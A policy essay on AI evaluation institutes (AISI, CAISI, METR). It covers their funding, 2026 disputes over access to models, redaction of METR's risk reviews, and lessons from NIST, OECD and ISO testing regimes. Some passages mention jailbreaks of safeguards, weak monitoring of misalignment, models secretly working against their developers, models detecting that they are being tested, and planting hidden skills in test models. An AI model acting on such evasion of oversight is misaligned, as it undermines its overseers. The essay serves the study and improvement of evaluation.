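Britain and the US have institutes that do similar work with very different resources. The figures below come mainly from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in Transformer.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | Almost six times CAISI's, or a little under $90 million | About $15 million, a third of it from a loan |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small, but with some of Washington's strongest technical talent |
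| Director | An interim director from September 2025, previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ | Collin Burns, removed in April 2026 after four days; then Chris Fall |
| Senior technical leader | Jade Leung, chief technology officer since 2024 | Paul Christiano, head of AI safety |

AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It also appears to find more vulnerabilities than CAISI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models list several that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

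More money probably buys better testing, but this comparison can't prove it, because the institutes differ in many other ways. CAISI can do classified work that a developer's public report might not mention, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Evaluators from other agencies can also join CAISI's tests, so its headcount understates the number of people available to it. AISI does much besides testing, including research on how AI affects society and grants for outside scientists.

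The cause could also run the other way, since a government that wants to listen to its evaluators may give them both more money and more influence. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to the White House's decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6, even though CAISI seems to have tested Mythos days before Anthropic took it offline. A larger budget might not have given CAISI more influence over those decisions.

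The turnover of directors is equally hard to interpret. The White House removed Burns partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, his former employer, but two sources told Transformer that CAISI's testing and research continued. An institute can apparently keep working after losing its director if its technical staff stay, although sudden removals could make experts less willing to join.

CAISI's record is also some evidence that an evaluation body does not need hundreds of staff. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 with a small team and budget. A bill that the House science committee considered in June would raise its funding to $20 million, while the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million. The larger sum would be a better test of whether a lack of money was limiting CAISI's work.

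### Could fewer people keep tests working?

Stein and colleagues themselves give one reason a public body might need fewer staff over time. In industries such as aviation and healthcare, public bodies learned from years of direct access, wrote clearer guidelines and gradually let private auditors do more. AI evaluation could follow the same path, but only once its methods settle. That still looks some way off, because a procedure that AISI considered acceptable for one generation of models was dangerous with a later one.

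Keeping tests private would help them stay valid longer, because their tasks would be less likely to end up in training data. Professionals wrote the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval privately, for example. But OpenAI says this approach takes a lot of resources, because it needs experts to write the tasks and trained reviewers to grade the answers. Secrecy also doesn't stop models from reaching the top score, and it leaves fewer outsiders to notice mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro because Scale AI had published 731 of the tasks. The owner of a private test has to find the faults itself or pay someone it trusts to do so.

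Software can also generate new tasks faster than models can memorise them. Dan and colleagues mention two projects, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that keep collecting fresh problems from public code. But automatic collection also introduced many of SWE-Bench Pro's faults. Programmers wrote the original reports and tests for colleagues who could ask questions, while a model had to get everything right from one description. Newly collected tasks would leak less but would still need checking.

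The strongest case for smaller teams is that AI agents can now do much of that checking. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro started with an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks. Agents then inspected each one, ran its tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, which was more expensive, and identified 249. OpenAI concluded the agents had found the same general problems but had been more cautious. It also thinks such faults have recently become much easier to find.

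By a rough estimate, agents may have saved more than two-thirds of the review work in the repair of SWE-Bench Pro. If the contractors spent most of their 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks, each task took about two hours. At that rate, reviewing all 731 tasks by hand would have taken nearly 1,500 hours.

The agents weren't reliable enough to work alone, though. Engineers rejected the agents' complaints about 45 of the 200 tasks. The final review then changed the instructions of 116 tasks that neither of the last two agent checks had flagged, mostly by adding details that the hidden tests required.

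Using an AI agent as the auditor might also favour models similar to that agent. Dan and colleagues looked for unfair tasks by studying the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they were more likely to fix tasks that were unfair to those two models than tasks unfair only to others. Any advantage was probably small, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 still scored 97.5%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator could reduce the risk by using models from several developers as auditors.

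AISI is automating parts of its work too. In 2026 it released one tool that stops a test when the results are precise enough and another that helps staff follow what an agent did. In early July it also described using advanced models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. These searches didn't prevent the incident later that month, which came partly from a deliberate decision to allow internet access. An automated check can confirm that a system matches its design, but people still have to decide whether the design is safe for a more capable model.

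Private evaluators also need staff. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its models from inside the company. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is two person-years of work on one question at one company: whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against its intentions without its safeguards detecting it.

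## Whether access and freedom to publish last without legal backing

Outside evaluators can work inside an AI company only if the company agrees. AISI, CAISI and METR also need the company's consent to test an unreleased model, or a closed model without its safeguards. In 2026, with such consent, METR got deeper access inside a developer than it had ever had. AISI, which has far more money than METR and a public mandate, was denied access to a major model, and nobody publicly explained why.

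### How AISI lost access and got it back

The US government had already shown in June how suddenly it could act. On June 12 it banned all foreign nationals, including those employed by American companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all users a day later. Britain lobbied for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who put its chances at zero. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on June 30. AISI lost less than it might have because it had tested both models before their release, but other institutes were alarmed. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports that delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked the US to share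 relevant information earlier next time.

On September 1 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, and AISI wasn't one of them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a Commons committee that AISI lacked access.

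It is still unclear why AISI was excluded. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies. But Anthropic said in an announcement, quoted in enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the dispute, that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. That suggests the government already had some say over who got the model, though it doesn't show that the government had ordered Anthropic to exclude AISI.

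Anthropic and OpenAI released more models on September 22: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. It cited an unnamed senior US official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House and Anthropic didn't immediately respond.

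The US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a few weeks earlier. Perhaps US agencies had finished with Astra first, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

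On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* had no immediate comment from Trump's spokespeople or the two companies. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas Politico's story had been about OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. AISI has since published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It's less clear whether it ever received Mythos 5.1.

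Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's, so the real gap could have been longer or shorter. Even 17 days would be serious, because AISI's quickest set of tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. It could use up all the time between a developer finishing a model and releasing it.

Official records contain little about which developers give AISI access to their models before release. When an MP asked in January 2026 which had done so with their newest models, Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under that policy, the public usually learns that a developer has refused access only through a leak or the right question from a committee.

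### Would a British law have changed the outcome?

A British law would probably have made no difference to the June ban. Anthropic is an American company, and it would have obeyed a binding American order over a British demand for the same model. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House. But the Commission couldn't yet enforce its rules on AI models, so the EU's case is weak evidence of what a regulator with enforcement powers could have achieved.

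The September case was different because the White House had reportedly only made a request. A company with a legal duty to AISI would have had a respectable reason to decline, or at least to press for a quick review. It might still have complied if it judged that annoying the White House would harm it more than a British fine.

The law's effect would depend on its wording. A law that required a test before a developer could sell a model in Britain would not have made Anthropic let AISI test Mythos 5.1, because that model went only to organisations in the US. A broader law could cover every advanced model from any company that does business in Britain. But to enforce it in a case like this, ministers would have to punish a company for following its own government's wishes about a model that nobody in Britain could buy, and few ministers would probably do that.

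For models on general sale, a pre-sale test would give AISI more leverage. A company could wait for AISI after finishing the American review, or it could skip the British market for a while. Either way, British customers would get the model later, but AISI would see it before they did.

A statute would help most when the company itself is the obstacle. In a House of Lords debate on June 16, a peer complained that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable before their launch, including some that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have the power to delay a launch. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister's reply that AISI had tested the models and the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves. In that case, AISI had all the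 access it needed but could not make Anthropic delay the launch.

An agreement between the two governments would deal with the September problem more directly than a British statute. AISI and CAISI already have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer, but it evidently didn't prevent the request. A firmer agreement could let both institutes start testing on the same day, or limit how long an American review can hold up a British one. It would still last only as long as both governments wanted it. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

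### What companies have allowed voluntarily

In its 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute compared developers' arrangements for outside testing, using company documents and the companies' survey answers.

| Developer | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not stated | Early versions of the model | Evaluators can publish after company review and possible redaction |
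| OpenAI | Two to three weeks | A version without safety training or filters | Evaluators need approval for pre-release work, but not for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind | Three to five weeks | Safety filters switched off | Google's own staff wrote the reports |
| xAI | More than five weeks | A version without safety training or filters | Evaluators can publish after company review and possible redaction |
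| Z.ai | Not stated | A version without safety training or filters | Evaluators can publish without approval once the model is out |

The index lists no such arrangements for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The times in the table are each company's maximum, so many evaluators probably got less. In three weeks AISI could complete its first tier of tests and perhaps its second, but probably not its third.

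Longer access doesn't guarantee a better test. xAI reported the longest access but didn't name its evaluators, and neither did Google, so outsiders can't judge whether they were any good. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after its own staff were using the model widely, which is too late to warn of a danger inside the company. xAI and Z.ai reported that their outside tests finished before their staff were using their models widely.

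Four companies described the deepest access they give evaluators, and none went beyond letting evaluators send requests to a less restricted model. Under the EU's code of practice, evaluators should get more, including a view of what happens inside the model and access to relevant training data. The companies didn't mention training data in their answers.

Access deepened considerably in 2026, at least for METR. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models and read their raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic then gave METR interviews with staff and about 11 weeks of internal data on how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* dates this work from mid-August to late October.

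Those dates include the whole period in which the White House was reportedly keeping new models from AISI. METR has no public mandate, yet it was receiving Anthropic's internal data while AISI, a government institute, waited. The two cases aren't exactly alike, because METR was studying the pace of research rather than attacking Mythos 5.1. Still, being American seems to have mattered more for access than having official status. It doesn't fully protect an evaluator, because a ban like June's would also shut out a US evaluator's foreign staff, and Anthropic responded to the June ban by turning the models off for everybody.

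METR is fairly open about how much its conclusions depend on what a company shows it. In its June 2026 progress report, METR explains that deeper access removed caveats its earlier projects had needed. But those caveats can return when a company shares less. METR called its October 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk assessments "relatively lightweight" because it had only one internal document to work from.

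### The halt to CAISI's reports

A government can also restrict its own evaluators. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer reported both events, but not who gave the June order or why. CAISI continued testing, so the order seems to have affected public access to the results more than the testing itself.

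The halt was either short or partial, since CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out after the June order. But both reports are about Chinese models, and they include scores for American models mainly as a comparison that makes the Chinese ones look weaker. An administration that wants American companies to win has little reason to suppress reports like these. CAISI's freedom to publish would face a much harder test if its staff found a serious danger in an unreleased American model and wanted to say so publicly.

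CAISI has no legal right to publish, and its duties aren't set out in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House science committee in June, would put its existing role into statute. According to Transformer, this would help insulate CAISI from political pressure. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it wouldn't necessarily let CAISI publish against the administration's wishes, because a law can create an office and still let its political superiors decide what it publishes. Even the EU's rules don't oblige the Commission to publish what it finds.

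Joint testing may offer some protection. If two institutes hold the same results, a government that silences its own institute can't be sure the findings will stay private. This works only when both institutes have access, and the White House's reported request in September would have ended that shared access.

AISI has a better record of publishing its results, including unwelcome ones on GPT-6 Astra. But its mandate also comes from government policy, and ministers already choose not to disclose which models it is testing. A future government could withhold the results too without changing any law.

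### What METR saw and readers couldn't

Private evaluators often need the developer's permission to publish, though not a minister's. METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish its October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review examines Anthropic's argument that, as of July 2026, its models had a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on aims the company never intended.

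METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

The three reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples left out of the public version. From those examples, they concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore probably trust the monitoring too much. Someone who also read METR's review would know to trust it less, but couldn't tell how bad the examples were or whether METR had read too much into them. Relying on METR's word is better than relying on Anthropic's, since METR has less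 reason to flatter Anthropic, but the result still isn't reproducible.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing its comments, and these didn't alter their conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the veto is harmless, because a vetoed review may never become public.

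METR had published criticism of Anthropic before. In a May 2026 review, it found that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on how the two differed, so readers could see both the initial verdict and how the company's response had changed it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report that March, however, it had seen five passages that were missing from the public version, and readers had to trust METR about those.

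The trade-off between access and openness was clearest in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private copy of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

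The published work omits much of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most shaped METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic's research.

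This leaves outsiders unable to settle whether the models had crossed the threshold. METR called it plausible in its review that they had. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. All three readings may be reasonable. The answer mattered to investors as well as safety researchers, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

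Earlier in the year, redaction had mattered much less. For the report on four developers, each company chose which of its non-public evidence METR could reveal but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the hidden information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement does the company no harm and tells readers how far they can rely on the public evidence, so every outside review could include one.

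### Who controls what embedded evaluators publish

In autumn 2026 Anthropic offered better terms, giving six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level so far.

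| METR's work on Anthropic | What METR could see | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 review | The internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| November 2026 review | A private risk report, internal data and interviews with staff | Any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had happened |
| Employee-level access | Internal tools and ordinary conversations with staff | Only certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |

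Under the newest terms, METR can also describe the kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, which should discourage frivolous redactions. Redactions about architecture need the most scrutiny, because if Anthropic adopted a design that made its models' reasoning harder to read, it might be entitled to remove the most worrying detail in METR's report.

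Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few people and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

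Gyges wrote in September, in response to a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give evaluators lasting access, including to how the company trains its models. The terms that followed answer part of the criticism, because Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's reports, but they don't answer the point about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. Those banks can't remove inspectors over a report they dislike, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's laptops and METR would have no legal way to get them back.

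Even so, voluntary access has so far produced more than legal compulsion. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, but its first known use of its powers was to send companies written questions. METR was inside Anthropic within weeks of Amodei's pledge, and its six researchers there may learn things in conversation that no formal request would reveal.

Evaluators can't plan their work around access they might lose. AISI can spend months building a cyber range and then find that the model it most wants to test is unavailable. Losing access just before a release also leaves a gap in any series of results, and testing the model afterwards can't replace an early warning. Legal backing could help even if it guaranteed less depth of access than companies now volunteer. For example, a law could require a developer to give notice before ending an evaluator's access and prevent it from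 blocking publication of results from completed tests. Neither rule would have helped AISI against the White House, and CAISI would need a separate right to publish that its own government couldn't suspend.

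## What allows results from different laboratories to be compared and built on

A gap in one evaluator's results would matter less if another laboratory could fill it. While AISI waited for new models in September 2026, a partner institute with access could have run AISI's tests on those models and added the scores to AISI's series. The partner would have needed a copy of the tests, the staff and equipment to run them, some proof that it got the same results as AISI, and records detailed enough to match AISI's settings.

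### Who could repeat the joint exercises

The government institutes that ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025 should be good at repeating each other's work. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to code what each of the ten member institutes did in each exercise. They distinguish "design authority", which is deciding what to test and how to score it, from "infrastructure authority", which is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test depends on.

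Every institute that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in it. Most of the others ran models at least once, but Kenya and Canada have no documented runs.

| Institute | Exercises with a documented role | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, UK | 3 each | 3 each |
| Australia | 2 | 2 |
| US, Japan, France, South Korea, EU AI Office | 2 each | 1 each |
| Canada, Kenya | 2 each | 0 |

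In the July 2025 exercise on agents, Kenya's staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and built the tools for them. Apart from the leaders, France was the only other participant to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and set the rules for scoring them. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the tests or reuse the material. If a new model had come out a month later, Kenya might not have been able to test it with the tasks its own staff had written.

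The automated graders in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had the Kiswahili speakers who could spot a bad grade, but it did not control the grader.

Money doesn't fully explain who ran the models, because Canada is rich and its role was close to Kenya's. Canada may have preferred to translate and analyse.

Adan and colleagues also examined twelve projects that evaluated AI in African languages or settings between 2022 and 2025, including Kenya's work in two of the joint exercises. None documented standing infrastructure, meaning dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate but no documented computers of its own.

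Most of the projects that ran models relied on grants or free credits from technology companies, both of which run out. IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, depended on five short-term sources of support. A team funded this way can publish a good result and then be unable to test the next model, which leaves no series of results to compare over time.

Some of this work needs very little hardware. The Ugandan group Sunbird AI used about 20 hours on high-end chips for a study of speech recognition. Researchers in Barcelona used a single ordinary graphics card to test a model on ultrasound scans from five African countries. The African hospitals supplied the images but had no documented part in the design or analysis. Adan and colleagues conclude that the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation rather than hardware. This conclusion probably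 doesn't apply to long cyber tests on the strongest models, which need far more computing power.

Adan and colleagues state most of the limits of this evidence. They worked from public documents, so "not documented" may only mean that nobody wrote it down, and the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members'. They can't tell whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it. The twelve projects aren't a representative sample, and three researchers settled the ratings by discussion.

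One of their conclusions is also weaker than it looks. They report that no team that controlled only the test's design achieved more than "partial" independence. But they rate independence as "high" only if a team also controls how the test is run, so the result follows almost entirely from their definition. The record of who ran the models is more useful because it doesn't depend on that definition.

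### What developers have promised about replication

Even a well-equipped laboratory can't repeat a test on a closed model without the developer's help. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), the research group SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company had promised that outsiders would replicate its tests of dangerous abilities, and another was whether it had promised the same for its tests of safeguards.

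| Company | Replication of ability tests | Replication of safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere, G42 | 0% | 10% |
| Magic, Naver, Nvidia | 0% | 0% |

All twelve companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently.

These scores may overstate the promises, because a company could also earn credit by outsourcing a test. An outside firm might run the test better than the company would have, but that would still produce only one result. Anthropic earned its 50% for safeguards by committing to share its evaluation materials publicly, which would help others replicate its tests but doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

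The ratings cover written promises, not behaviour, and involve a good deal of judgement. In at least one case, practice has since gone further than the ratings show, because Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's reports. But that arrangement covers only one evaluator, and a framework could make the same promise to any qualified laboratory.

A promise in a framework can also have legal force. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that promised replication and then refused it might therefore be fined, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

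### One laboratory tests every vendor's face recognition software

Face recognition companies routinely let an outsider test their products. NIST, the US standards agency, has run these tests since 1994. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* describes them as voluntary and open to anyone. They work like this:

1. The developer signs an agreement and adapts its software to an interface that NIST publishes, so that NIST can run every product in the same way. Participation is free and open to developers worldwide, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024).
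2. The developer runs the software on a small set of validation images and sends NIST an encrypted copy.
3. NIST runs the same images and checks that it gets identical output.
4. NIST times the software and then tests it on large collections of unpublished photographs.
5. NIST publishes the results in a report that also covers other developers' software, and updates the report whenever a new product completes the test.

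The validation step takes little work and would be useful for AI evaluation. It confirms that the software works the same way at NIST as it did at the developer's office before anyone looks at a score. A similar check might have caught the fault in Amazon's hosting service that made gpt-oss reason for the same length of time at every setting.

NIST tries to keep its test photographs useful by limiting what developers can learn from them. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that developers get no sample of the test images and that their software may not learn from those images during the test. If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports. A developer can submit new software only once every four months, partly to limit how fast it can tune its product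 to the test. Grother called testing on unseen images the "gold standard" because it leaves fewer opportunities to cheat (Route Fifty, *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*, 2018).

NIST can compare face recognition algorithms from across the industry because it tests them in one laboratory on the same set of photographs. In December 2019 it published a study of nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. The study found that most of the algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. Separate tests by each company could hardly have shown how widespread these differences were.

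NIST has a standing mandate and permanent expert staff, but it isn't a regulator and can't force anyone to take part in its tests. Much of the pressure to take part comes from customers. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* notes that public and private buyers often expect a NIST result, and some contracts require one. This somewhat supports the case for an expert institute without legal powers, provided that its results affect sales.

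Face recognition software is easier for NIST to test than language models would be. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so NIST doesn't need a grader to interpret a long answer. Its staff also don't have to work to get the best performance out of the software, as AISI does with a language model. Most importantly, NIST receives the complete product and can run it without an internet connection. Developers of closed AI models guard their weights much more closely, and tests of agents often need tools and a simulated network. NIST's method would transfer most easily to question sets and open-weight models.

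NIST's series also has gaps, because NIST tests a developer's two newest algorithms on all its current datasets but may not run older ones on new photographs. It archives the old reports, so readers can still see how an older algorithm did on the old test.

### Many laboratories follow one set of rules for chemicals

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a system that allows chemical safety data from one country to be used in others. Under its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), each participating country must accept data from any other for assessment if the laboratory followed the agreed methods and standards of practice. According to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*, all 38 OECD members and seven other countries take part, and the system saves around €309 million a year.

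The system has three parts. The most visible is the Test Guidelines, a collection of more than 160 published test methods. Member countries have changed the collection almost every year, and in July 2015 they added six methods and updated 11.

The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice govern how a laboratory plans, runs and records a study. One named director is responsible for the whole study, and people who aren't involved in it check that the laboratory follows the rules. Changes the director makes to the plan after the study starts are called "amendments", and accidental departures from the plan are called "deviations". AI evaluators could benefit from adopting this distinction. AISI already approves its plans before it connects to a model, but readers of a published AI evaluation often can't tell which later changes were deliberate.

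The last part is inspection. In 1989 the OECD's members agreed to inspect laboratories and audit their studies. According to the Government of Canada, they also limited the duty to accept data to countries that had set up a monitoring authority. OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes how the OECD in turn sends evaluators to check each country's monitoring programme. Eight years after agreeing to accept each other's data, governments apparently wanted more assurance than published methods and promises of good practice could give. This is some evidence that published protocols are not enough on their own.

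A chemical company can pay a laboratory to test the company's own product. Having to follow a fixed method gives the laboratory less room to please its customer, even though the arrangement looks like the one that failed with credit rating agencies. For example, the laboratory couldn't choose the easier of two test formats if the agreed method specified the harder one.

Countries still decide which tests to require and how to interpret the results, so two governments can accept the same study of a chemical and disagree about whether to allow it. This seems a sensible model for AI, because governments could probably agree on a score long before they agreed on how much risk to accept.

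| System | Standing authority | Legal powers | Continuous expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face recognition tests | Yes, at NIST | None; demand from buyers instead | One team at NIST |
| OECD chemical testing | Yes, at the OECD and national monitoring authorities | Countries must accept each other's data and inspect laboratories | Inspectors, experts who revise the methods, and the laboratories' own staff |
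| The joint AI exercises | The institutes have mandates, but each exercise was a separate project | None used | Yes at the main institutes, but not every member ran models |

The OECD system therefore relies on all three conditions, though no single body has to meet them all. Its main legal duty falls on governments rather than companies. Companies supply the data because national laws often require them to do so before registering a product.

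Chemical testing differs most from AI evaluation in what is tested. A chemical is the same substance in every laboratory and will be the same next year. Unlike a chemical, an AI model needs a harness, can memorise a published method, and can detect signs that it is being tested. AI developers also release new models so often that methods which governments revise once a year might already be out of date.

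Good Laboratory Practice also concerns how a laboratory is organised, not whether its tests measure anything worthwhile, so an AI laboratory could document every step of a weak elicitation attempt and still pass inspection.

### Checking whether a laboratory gets the right answer

Other industries have a way to detect wrong results from careful laboratories. Much of it is based on two international standards, ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO/IEC 17043.

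ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for laboratories that test or calibrate things. To be accredited, a laboratory must show an outside body that its staff are competent and its methods are valid for their purpose. It must also estimate the uncertainty of its results where that applies, and keep records that would let someone repeat the work. Accreditation usually covers particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water might not be accredited to measure bacteria. One body can both accredit laboratories and inspect them under the OECD's rules. The Irish National Accreditation Board does both (*Good Laboratory Practice (GLP)*, 2023).

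Laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025 also have to compare their results with other laboratories' where they can, often through proficiency testing. An organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories, which analyse it in their normal way without knowing the answer. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for organisers, such as making sure that the samples are uniform and stable. Otherwise, the laboratories might disagree only because their samples differed.

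One common way to score a laboratory is:

score = (laboratory's result − reference value) / √(u² + v²)

Here u is the standard uncertainty of the laboratory's result and v is that of the reference value. A score between −2 and 2 is normally acceptable, a score of 3 or more in either direction is a failure, and anything in between is a warning. A laboratory that understates its uncertainty makes its score worse, which discourages false confidence.

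### How a reference model could test the evaluators

AI evaluators could use a frozen model with known abilities as their sample. A round might go like this:

1. The organiser takes an open-weight model and trains it in a new skill that appears only under certain conditions, such as when the model has a particular tool or enough tokens. The skill should be a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, such as breaking into systems written in an invented programming language.
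2. The organiser tests the model thousands of times under those conditions to establish the reference value and its uncertainty.
3. It freezes the weights and the hosting software, and publishes a digital fingerprint so that each laboratory can confirm it has an identical copy.
4. Several laboratories test the model with their usual methods, then return their scores, uncertainties and full logs.
5. The organiser scores the laboratories and uses the logs to find out why any of them failed.

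Suppose the model's true success rate is estimated at 50%, with a standard uncertainty of 1 percentage point, and each laboratory makes 200 independent attempts. A laboratory that measures 45% has an uncertainty of about 3.5 points. Its score is −5 / √(3.5² + 1²), or about −1.4, which chance could easily explain. A laboratory that measures 38% scores about −3.4 and fails. It might find in its logs that its token limit was too low or that its harness never gave the model the right tool.

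The organiser could test attacks on safeguards in a similar way, by planting ten weaknesses in a model and counting how many each team finds. AISI won't publish its attack methods, so outsiders can't check them. A good result on planted weaknesses would show that the methods are effective, while keeping them secret.

The joint exercise of November 2024 came close to proficiency testing, because three institutes ran the same mathematics test on the same model and then investigated why their scores differed. But nobody knew the right score in advance, so if all three had made the same mistake, they would have agreed and missed it.

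Laboratories might try harder than usual on a reference model because they knew someone was checking them. The organiser could disguise the model as an ordinary job, but experienced staff might recognise it. The answer would soon spread after each round, so the next would need a new skill or new weaknesses.

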